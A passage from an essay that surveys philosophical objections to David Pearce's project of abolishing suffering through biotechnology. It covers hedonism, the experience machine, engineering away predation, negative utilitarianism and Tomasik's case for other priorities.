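1. What people now mean by "going wrong" is inseparable from unpleasant experience.
2. Once engineers have removed the biological basis of unpleasant experience, nobody will be able to have any.
3. So nothing in anyone's life could then go wrong in the present sense.

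Pearce allows that something similar might survive, since scientists would still need to notice their mistakes and bodies would still need to register damage. But he thinks ill effects that never make anyone suffer are a fantasy, and suggests that a "happy dystopia" may be a contradiction in terms.

The argument depends on its first premise, which Pearce supports by pointing to where the concept came from. That origin is not enough to establish the premise. People presumably first formed the idea of illness from feeling ill, yet a doctor who finds a painless tumour still calls it an illness. Similarly, people may have learned what misfortune is by suffering, and then recognised misfortunes that nobody feels. Many people think a woman is unlucky in her marriage if her husband deceives her all her life, even if she never finds out. If an asteroid painlessly destroyed a civilisation of blissful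 people, most observers would say that something had gone very wrong.

Someone who denies this must hold that nothing is bad for people unless it feels bad. That is the hedonism in dispute, so the argument can persuade only those who already accept hedonism. Even many hedonists should reject the argument. Pearce writes that on any utilitarian analysis immoral acts would become impossible once suffering had ended. Only a strict negative utilitarian can accept this conclusion, because classical utilitarians also count the loss of pleasure as a harm. For them, a vandal who reduced a million people from ecstasy to mild contentment would do great harm without causing any pain.

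Pearce makes the point more cautiously in the 2009 essay. He admits that engineers might unwittingly create a fool's paradise, and says only that surprises that hurt nobody are very different from surprises that hurt someone. This is plausible, and it is a reason to prefer his utopia to earlier ones, whose failures ended in famine and terror. But it does not cover the transition, which he expects to be stressful and full of conflict, because people could still suffer from any mistake made during it.

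### McCormick's reply

Charles McCormick responds to the essay in *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, which is undated and appears on the same website, huxley.net. He first argues that genetic engineering and advanced medicine go to those who can pay. In his view, a treatment reaches everyone only when withholding it would be costly or dangerous, or when it has become cheap, and by then the rich usually have something better. Pearce partly answers this objection. He expects genetic and virtual technologies to behave like information, which costs almost nothing to copy, and in "High-Tech Jainism" (2014) he points to the steep fall in the price of genome sequencing. But besides sequencing, parents would need clinics, laboratories and skilled staff, which nobody can copy the way they copy information. Even if prices eventually fell, that would not help people born while they were still high.

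McCormick then supposes that everyone has access and that the technology works as promised. He would still worry, because he thinks unhappy people lead social change. In his view, the people who challenge an unjust order are those who suffer from it, and others understand them through their own experience of pain. He grants that happier people might find it easier to be altruistic, but thinks Pearce has to rule out the possibility that they would simply look after their own happiness. Pearce's evidence about submissive rats is relevant to whether people would dare to resist, but it does not show whether they would notice an injustice that distressed nobody, or care enough to correct it.

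Virtual reality makes the problem more acute, and McCormick can quote Pearce in support. Pearce predicts that drugs combined with virtual worlds will probably eclipse everything else on offer, and suggests that people who crave power could satisfy the craving there. McCormick asks why anyone with such a paradise would bother with the duller and messier real world. Pearce himself wonders who would run the machinery behind the virtual worlds and whether it could ever be safe to be "totally nice and totally happy", but says that the subject needs many books. In the 2014 essay he objects to universal wireheading on moral grounds, and applies the same objection to an imagined alien civilisation that turned inwards too soon and never rescued the animals of Earth. He therefore shares McCormick's worry, but does not answer it in his essay.

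Pearce also offers little on who would control the genome. McCormick expects parents to choose children who match the ideals of beauty that dominant groups impose, and fears that institutions will influence the choice in the name of the common good. Pearce calls for elaborate safeguards, but his main example is voters scrutinising the DNA of political candidates. This would protect the public from dangerous leaders, but it would also give a great deal of power to whoever decided which genes were dangerous.

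McCormick adds that people engineered to be incapable of cruelty would have lost their free will. This objection is less convincing, because people don't usually consider a kind person unfree just because she could not bring herself to torture a child, and Pearce mostly describes changing what people want. The objection would be stronger if engineers left the cruel desires in place and blocked people from acting on them.

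Pearce dismisses people who find his paradise distasteful by saying they see it through "darkened minds", because an unenriched brain corrupts whatever it is used to express. McCormick's best question is how Pearce transcended his own darkened mind. If people with ordinary brains cannot judge paradise, they cannot recommend it either. Pearce himself writes that until people have tried a drug, they hardly know what they are praising or condemning.

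The essay offers no reply, but part of Pearce's case survives. People in agony know that agony is bad without knowing what paradise is like, so the argument for ending suffering can rest on experience they already have. His assurances about sublime art, universal love and a life richer than any we can conceive lack that support, and his opponents' distaste for these prospects is as uninformed as his enthusiasm.

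### Would the happiness be authentic?

Even if the castes and the Controllers were gone and everyone had freely chosen engineered happiness, one complaint would remain. It is that the happiness would not be authentic, because it would not really be the person's own or would not reflect how things are.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave this complaint its standard form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone who plugged in would float in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, unaware of the tank, while seeming to write a great novel or make a friend. Nozick thought that most people would refuse, and offered three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and a body in a tank is not brave, kind or witty. And they want contact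 with a reality that humans have not made. If these reasons are good, more matters to people than how their lives feel from the inside. But people might also refuse because they fear the machine would break down or are attached to a familiar life, so a refusal does not reliably show what they value.

The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, brought the same concern to medicine in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). Its example of debased contentment was soma, because the drug completely cuts feeling off from living. It also imagined a young man who takes ecstasy at a party, tells a stranger that he loves her and asks her to marry him. His feeling may be just like love, but nothing about her has inspired it. The Council held that most people want to feel good about themselves "only as a result of being good and doing good". But it thought that antidepressants often restore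 the link between a patient's feelings and their life, so it did not argue that every mood-altering drug is like soma.

Pearce has two replies to this kind of objection, one much better than the other. In the essay on Huxley, he says that engineered well-being will feel entirely natural. He argues that the sense that something is real is a chemical event in the brain, so engineers could strengthen it until paradise seemed more real than ordinary life does now. But everything in Nozick's machine seems real too, and a stronger feeling of reality would only make the illusion harder to detect.

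In his second reply, from the 2014 essay, Pearce names the experience machine and calls the choice between gritty reality and blissful delusion a false dilemma. Someone with a raised set point could keep their relationships, projects and critical judgement, and enjoy them more. He concedes that good moods can distort judgement, as bad ones do, and hopes that artificial intelligence and formal methods of decision-making will correct the bias. He also reports that there is no evidence that empathy or good character is rarer among hyperthymic people than among depressives. A lack of evidence does not prove that there is no difference, but his basic point is sound. Naturally cheerful people live in the real world and have real friendships, and a genetic change that gave others the same temperament would not have to deceive them.

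Pearce's proposal would still change how people respond to loss. The Council maintained that someone who cannot grieve has not truly loved, and that suffering less than a death deserves can diminish the person who has died. On gradients of bliss, a widow would know that her husband was dead and would feel less happy than before, but she would still feel good. Pearce acknowledges the difficulty when he describes a friend who says your death would make him sad but wouldn't spoil his whole day, since most people would think poorly of such a friend.

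The widow's response can be authentic if a fitting feeling only has to rank events correctly, so that a death feels far less pleasant than a wedding. A scale of pleasures can do that, but it isn't enough if some events call for a painful feeling. Pearce could answer that the widow's love shows in what she did for her husband and in what she would give to have him back. I think this answers the charge that she did not love him, but not the charge that contentment is the wrong response to his death.

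Huxley himself came to think that a drug could bring people closer to reality. In his last novel, *Island* (1962), the people of Pala take moksha-medicine, which they call the "reality revealer", a few times a year. It is almost the opposite of soma. Bernard refuses soma because he would rather be himself and nasty than somebody else and jolly, while the Palanese take their drug to find out who they are. Soma helps people avoid thinking about their lives, whereas a doctor asks young Palanese, before they first take moksha-medicine, what they will do with the experience once it has passed. When the crown prince objects that the visions are not real, the doctor compares them to music, which can change a life without depicting anything outside itself.

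Pearce cites *Island* as a sign that Huxley had softened towards drug-assisted paradise, though Pearce himself considers psychedelics too unpredictable to rely on. The novel supports him on one point, since it plausibly depicts a chemically induced state that deepens understanding. It gives less support to lifelong bliss, because the Palanese return to ordinary moods between doses and teach their children to accept suffering and death as part of life.

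Bernard's complaint would also not apply to the people Pearce most wants to create, because a child born with a high set point would have no gloomier self to give up. But Lenina, the cheerful woman who keeps urging soma on Bernard, has no such self either, because the World State shaped her tastes before she could have any of her own. She lacks the ability to ask whether her contentment is worth having. Pearce's children would need that ability, and they would have to use it without ever having felt the dissatisfaction that usually leads people to ask.

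## How have bioethicists and other critics received the project?

Few academic philosophers have discussed Pearce's manifesto at length, and those who name him usually give him a few sentences or paragraphs in a work about something else. The longer criticisms come from magazines, blogs and online essays, some of which Pearce hosts on his websites. Bioethicists have written far more about human enhancement in general. The President's Council on Bioethics, for example, wrote about many kinds of mood-altering drugs, and its arguments apply to Pearce because his plan is an extreme case.

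Hauskeller (2010) mentions Pearce in one sentence of *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, as one of the transhumanists who see a moral duty to improve human nature. He mainly argues that Nietzsche would not have approved of transhumanism, since Nietzsche denied that happiness is better than suffering and despised people who tried to improve humanity. Someone could use that denial to object to Pearce, but Hauskeller does not defend it himself.

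Pearce has had more influence on the ethics of wild animals. Moen (2016), in *The ethics of wild animal suffering*, names him and the philosopher Jeff McMahan as the most notable of the very few writers who have taken the subject seriously. Writers in that field have since adopted the term "paradise engineering", sometimes without attributing it to Pearce. Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, cite a 2022 paper by other philosophers for the phrase and cite Pearce only as a co-author of a 2024 article.

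The public has shown little enthusiasm for at least one version of the idea. According to Philosophy Now, 72 per cent of people in a poll for the BBC said they would not take a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. Yet 81 per cent wanted the government to aim for the greatest happiness rather than the greatest wealth. The drug question was about happiness, so the result does not show what people would accept to end severe suffering.

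### Should people wait until they are wiser?

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Pearce, admires the manifesto but urges caution. He told Katherine Power, for her 2006 article in Philosophy Now, that pain protects people, so anyone who removed it would have to replace it with something else, and that this would be much harder for emotional pain. He said that even hatred, jealousy and sadness have natural functions, so careless engineers might produce a sterile society. He advised people to go easy on paradise-engineering "until we have the wisdom to do it right".

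He still thought that people could eventually abolish suffering on Earth if they became wise enough. He also praised Pearce for taking the biology of happiness seriously, whereas most utilitarians are embarrassed by the idea of changing the brain and mention it only in footnotes.

On HedWeb, Pearce replies to the advice to wait by first raising what he calls a bootstrap problem. People may be able to foresee the consequences of enhancement only after enhancing themselves, so waiting for wisdom could mean waiting for ever. He then argues that how much risk is worth taking depends on how bad things already are. People demand more proof of safety from an improved aspirin than from a drug that might save AIDS patients. Pearce says it would be foolish for a society without pain to gamble on something better, but billions of humans and other animals are suffering severely now.

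Pearce's historical model is surgical anaesthesia. William Morton demonstrated it in Massachusetts in 1846, and within a year surgeons were using ether and chloroform in Europe, Asia and Australasia. Nobody understood how these drugs worked or had checked whether they caused delayed brain damage. Thirty years of trials would have been more prudent, but a generation of patients would have had to undergo surgery while fully conscious. Pearce admires the physician John Snow, who adopted anaesthetics early but standardised the doses and monitored his patients.

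This is a good argument for taking risks to treat people who are already in agony or despair, but a weaker one for changing the genes of future children, which is the route Pearce prefers. A surgical patient in 1847 was about to suffer, could agree to the risk and would usually wake up when the drug wore off. An embryo is not suffering and cannot consent, and a mistake in its genes could last for life and pass to its descendants. Pearce rightly points out that parents who leave their children's genes alone also pass on the biology of suffering, but the dangers of ordinary genes are at least familiar.

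One of Pearce's own examples supports Bostrom. Geneticists gave "Doogie" mice an extra copy of a gene that improved their memory, but the mice also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines ambitious parents copying the change too soon and raising child prodigies who are always in pain. He agrees that new mood-enhancers for people who are fairly content should be rigorously tested, so he and Bostrom hold similar views on enhancement. They still disagree about how much the suffering of others is a reason to move faster.

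### Freedom, morality and compulsion

Other critics reject the goal itself. *Objections to bioethical abolitionism from a non-hedonistic perspective* collects several of their complaints. Pearce published the undated paper, written by an academic who asked to remain anonymous, on his own site, HedWeb. Adam Riggio, one of the critics it quotes, compares Pearce's vision to an everlasting session of masturbation and prefers a utopia that people build by their own labour. Pearce answers that happy people often get more done. The academic largely agrees, but thinks some people would stop working if they could live without discomfort.

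Robert Ettinger, who wrote in favour of cryonics, disliked the idea of always doing what is best without "any taint at all of pain". The anonymous author adds a finding by the psychologist Joe Forgas that happy people rely more on their own preferences and pay less attention to social norms. Pearce wants to improve people's morals as well as their moods. He also hopes that nobody will need morality once suffering has ended. The author replies that Kantians would still object to using people as mere means, and that cowardice would still be a vice. Both replies are sound, since neither wrong depends on anyone being in pain.

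The political scientist Charles Rubin criticizes Pearce's idea of interstellar rescue missions by imagining one coming to Earth. He thinks people would be alarmed if an alien fleet arrived and promised to rebuild human psychology and the Earth's ecology, and such promises remind him of twentieth-century totalitarianism. Pearce replies that he wants to end only involuntary suffering, and that compulsion would defeat its purpose because even a hint of it distresses people.

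The anonymous author considers this restriction mainly tactical. The charge is harsh but has some basis, since someone who rejects compulsion only because it causes distress would not object to compulsion that distressed nobody. Pearce also gave his critics new material when Joy asked him whether human-like minds had any place in the future. He said no, and added that "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired". He also said that the old genomes will persist unless all prospective parents worldwide submit to editing their children's genes. He doesn't propose to force them, but supporters of a project that needs every parent's consent have a motive to proceed without it.

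Wesley Smith, one of the few bioethicists to attack Pearce by name, accuses him of a contradiction. Pearce gives a zebra the same moral value as a human child, yet he expects only humans to rescue every other species, which seems to make humans exceptional. But being able to help others does not make someone more valuable. Adults have duties to babies that babies do not have in return, and few people conclude that a baby's pain matters less.

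The paper ends with a compromise its author calls "Abolitionism light". Biotechnology would end unbearable suffering and despair but leave people enough sensitivity to pain to protect themselves, and enough sadness for those who want it. The author argues that only a negative utilitarian has to demand more, because other people think happiness or another good can compensate for a tolerable amount of suffering. This version would keep most of what makes the project urgent. It would also be easier to defend, since its defenders would not first have to prove that degrees of pleasure can serve every function of pain.

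### Would it be better to end all life?

*If Psychological Hedonism Is True*, despite calling itself a reply to Pearce, tries to prove something close to his conclusion. Its argument runs:

1. People who fully understood both happiness and suffering could not choose suffering.
2. A rational person chooses with that kind of vivid understanding.
3. The line between oneself and other people has no rational importance.
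4. So rational people would be as strongly moved by the happiness of others as by their own.

The third premise draws on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity and is highly controversial. The essay undermines the first premise by claiming that people truly understand suffering only while they are suffering, and happiness only while they are happy. Pearce holds a similar view about the memory of pain, though the essay notes that he merely asserts it. If the essay's claim is right, nobody can vividly understand both states at once, so nobody can make the comparison on which the argument depends. The argument's conclusion, that rational people maximise happiness, also differs from Pearce's view, which gives priority to reducing suffering.

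Pearce calls himself a "lexical" negative utilitarian, meaning that he always gives priority to reducing suffering and counts happiness only as a tie-breaker between outcomes with equal suffering. This is why his view seems to favour ending all life. Moen reports Pearce's thought experiment about a button that would quickly and painlessly destroy all sentient life, and Pearce's view that the loss of billions of happy animals could be justified.

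On the lexical view, whether the button is preferable depends on when someone could push it. If suffering had already ended and could never return, neither an empty world nor a blissful one would contain any, so the tie-breaker would favour the blissful one. At present, though, Pearce expects centuries more suffering on the way to paradise, and the button would end it at once. Under his rule no amount of later happiness can make up for that suffering, so he would have to prefer the button. Even in paradise he would have to prefer it unless the multiple genetic safeguards he proposes removed all chance of suffering returning.

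Pearce concedes that non-existence would have been better than life as it has been. He disclaims any plan for Armageddon and says that "the world has no OFF switch", but this practical answer would fail if someone developed a way to end all life. He also notes that classical utilitarians face a similar problem, since they would seem to want a superintelligence to destroy even a blissful civilisation if it could turn the same matter into something that felt more pleasure. That may be a difficulty for classical utilitarianism, but it does not defend negative utilitarianism.

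Pearce's defence is stronger when he separates the project from his own theory. He points out that the World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, that Isaiah prophesied a world without predators, and that no commandment forbids people to change their genes. Someone who supports the project for reasons like these has no reason to push the button. Bostrom made the same point to Power, adding that a great deal of suffering is simply bad by anybody's standards. However, these reasons support relieving suffering more clearly than they support a life in which nobody is ever disappointed.

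### Lions and the biosphere

In 2010, Pearce spoke at the H+ Summit, a transhumanist conference at Harvard. A New Atlantis blog post described his plan to redesign predators as "well-intentioned lunacy" and a call for "the destruction of Earth's biosphere". It also accused him of treating lions like serial killers, although lions cannot tell right from wrong.

Pearce replied in the comments that a killer's intentions are no comfort to the victim. If a lion attacked a child, people would rescue the child without asking whether the lion was to blame, and he thinks a zebra with a comparable capacity to suffer deserves the same help. This is a good answer to the point about lions, because the reason to help is the victim's pain. His answer about the biosphere is much weaker. He wrote that ending predation is computationally tractable because food chains have only half a dozen or so levels. But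 the number of levels is a poor measure of the difficulty, since each level contains many species that compete, spread disease and eat several kinds of food.

Philosophers had argued about predation long before Pearce. David George Ritchie asked Henry Salt, an early defender of animal rights, whether such rights would require people to protect worms from blackbirds and mice from cats. He meant the question to show that animal rights were absurd. Peter Singer answered in 1973 that interference would probably cause more suffering than it prevented, but that answer becomes less convincing as people learn to manage ecosystems. Utilitarians may eventually have to either turn nature into something like a well-run zoo or stop treating predation as an evil to be removed. Pearce accepts the zoo, or at least wildlife parks where lions are kept under surveillance and no longer prey on other animals.

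Defenders of wild nature say that animals flourish by using their own abilities, including the ability to escape. This is plausible for an adult gazelle but not for most wild animals because, as Moen points out, many species produce dozens or hundreds of young a year, most of which soon starve or get eaten. He uses estimates that imply there are roughly 700 billion wild birds and mammals, compared with about 25 billion livestock, and thinks predation causes only a small part of wild animals' suffering. If so, most of that suffering would continue even if lions were made vegetarian.

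Moen also finds gradients of bliss for animals needlessly complicated. He asks why people who could control nature that precisely would want animals to go on behaving as they do now. He suggests keeping members of every species in large parks and having far fewer animals elsewhere. Pearce had given a reason for the complexity in his comments on The New Atlantis, where he called his plan a costlier stopgap for "compassionate conservatives" who want to keep recognisable wildlife without its horrors. This did not persuade the blogger.

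*Nature without Suffering* (Bruers, Davis et al., 2024), a journal article Pearce wrote with five others, defends the idea more carefully. It proposes a future megaproject to turn predators into herbivores and control fertility to relieve the extra pressure on vegetation. Elsewhere Pearce recommends starting with small, self-contained ecosystems. In *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, an online discussion, he said such pilot studies were already feasible and that it would be unwise to leave the global ecosystem to philosophers. When he spoke to Joy in 2025, the pilot studies were still wholly theoretical.

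The academic objections have become more varied. Sandler and Palmer review the charges that a small, affluent group would be deciding what is best for other creatures, and that this group underestimates how complex ecosystems are. For example, a vaccine that saves one animal may leave another hungry. Supporters answer that this is why the whole system needs redesigning, but that answer undercuts the suggestion that people could proceed by small, safe steps. Sandler and Palmer also describe the uncomfortable implication that the collapse of wild vertebrate populations over the past fifty years begins to look like good news if wild lives are mostly bad and nobody can improve them.

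In a July conference talk, Lean (2026) argued that nature keeps generating things that people learn to value for their own sake, and that engineering it for welfare would cut off this source of future value. Pearce could reply that people would also find things to value in a redesigned biosphere. Even if they found fewer, Lean would still have to show why people's future appreciation of nature should outweigh the pain of the animals in it.

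### Support without utilitarianism

Paez (2019), in *A Kantian ethics of paradise engineering*, defends redesigning nature on the basis of animals' rights. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that the necessary genetic changes would be so deep that the animals would cease to exist. Paez replies that many harms come from things that cannot feel, such as physical processes, and can be stopped without altering any sentient creature. He adds that an animal can survive a change to its nature as long as its psychology persists over time. He then argues that redesign is a duty as well as permissible, because animals have a right to the resources they need for a reasonable life.

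If Paez is right, people can support much of Pearce's programme for wild animals without being utilitarians. The button would also no longer be a problem, since killing animals does not satisfy their right to live reasonably well. But that right requires only a good enough life, not the end of all suffering, let alone lifelong bliss, and Paez's argument does not cover humans. It therefore gives Pearce an independent foundation for something closer to Abolitionism light.

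### Are there better ways to reduce suffering?

Tomasik (2016) shares most of Pearce's values but thinks Pearce has chosen the wrong project. In *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, he credits the manifesto with helping to make suffering his main concern, and calls Pearce a friend and visionary. He objects that machines will probably replace most biological life within a few centuries, and that the machines might suffer in far greater numbers than animals ever have.

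Pearce denies that digital computers can suffer. He argues that a mind must bind many separate pieces of experience into one, which he thinks requires quantum effects that ordinary computers cannot use. He admits that this is a minority view, says that experiments could settle it, and accepts that being wrong would transform his project.

Tomasik's argument requires only a small chance that digital minds can suffer. To use invented numbers, if that chance were 1 per cent, and there were a thousand times as many digital minds as animals, the expected digital suffering would be 0.01 × 1,000, or ten times the animal total, assuming each suffered as much as an animal. This illustrates how large the problem might be, but doesn't show that anyone today can do much about it. A project with a smaller target could still do more good if it had a better chance of working.

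Tomasik would mostly prefer to influence who holds power in the future and what they value. He argues that even if biology survived and engineers perfected gradients of bliss, people who could still suffer might have a competitive edge and eventually take over. Bruce Charlton, then editor of the journal *Medical Hypotheses*, made a similar objection in *Philosophy Now*. He agreed with Pearce that happy people are often driven, but thought that a society that gave up some happiness for extra drive would defeat one that did not.

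Evolution produced suffering rather than gradients of bliss, which Tomasik takes as a hint that suffering gives a competitive advantage. The hint is weak, because evolution can only take small steps that each help an animal to reproduce, and Pearce thinks such steps could never have led to a blissful mind. Still, neither of them knows whether suffering gives an advantage. If it does, the project would need some worldwide authority to protect it from competitors, and Rubin's worry about totalitarianism would become harder to dismiss.

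In the shorter term, Tomasik thinks the human half of the project does not need his help, because drug companies and rich parents already want happier people. The animal half lacks that kind of support. Governments won't even abolish factory farming, and people hesitate to use gene drives on mosquitoes that contribute to huge numbers of human deaths, so he cannot imagine them using the same technology on a vast scale to help insects. He would rather support human activities that already reduce the number of small wild animals, such as some kinds of economic development, though many conservationists would find that at least as alarming as anything Pearce proposes.

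Tomasik is not alone among people who put suffering first. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) also includes a piece on reasons not to prioritise the abolitionist project. Pearce has become more hopeful about managing nature, and in a recent post on HedWeb he predicts that artificial intelligence will soon be able to watch over every cubic metre of the planet. But Tomasik had already argued that if civilisation becomes that advanced, redesigning ecosystems will be much easier and cheaper than it is now. Pearce's own timetable adds to the difficulty, because a project that needs several centuries may finish only after the change Tomasik expects.
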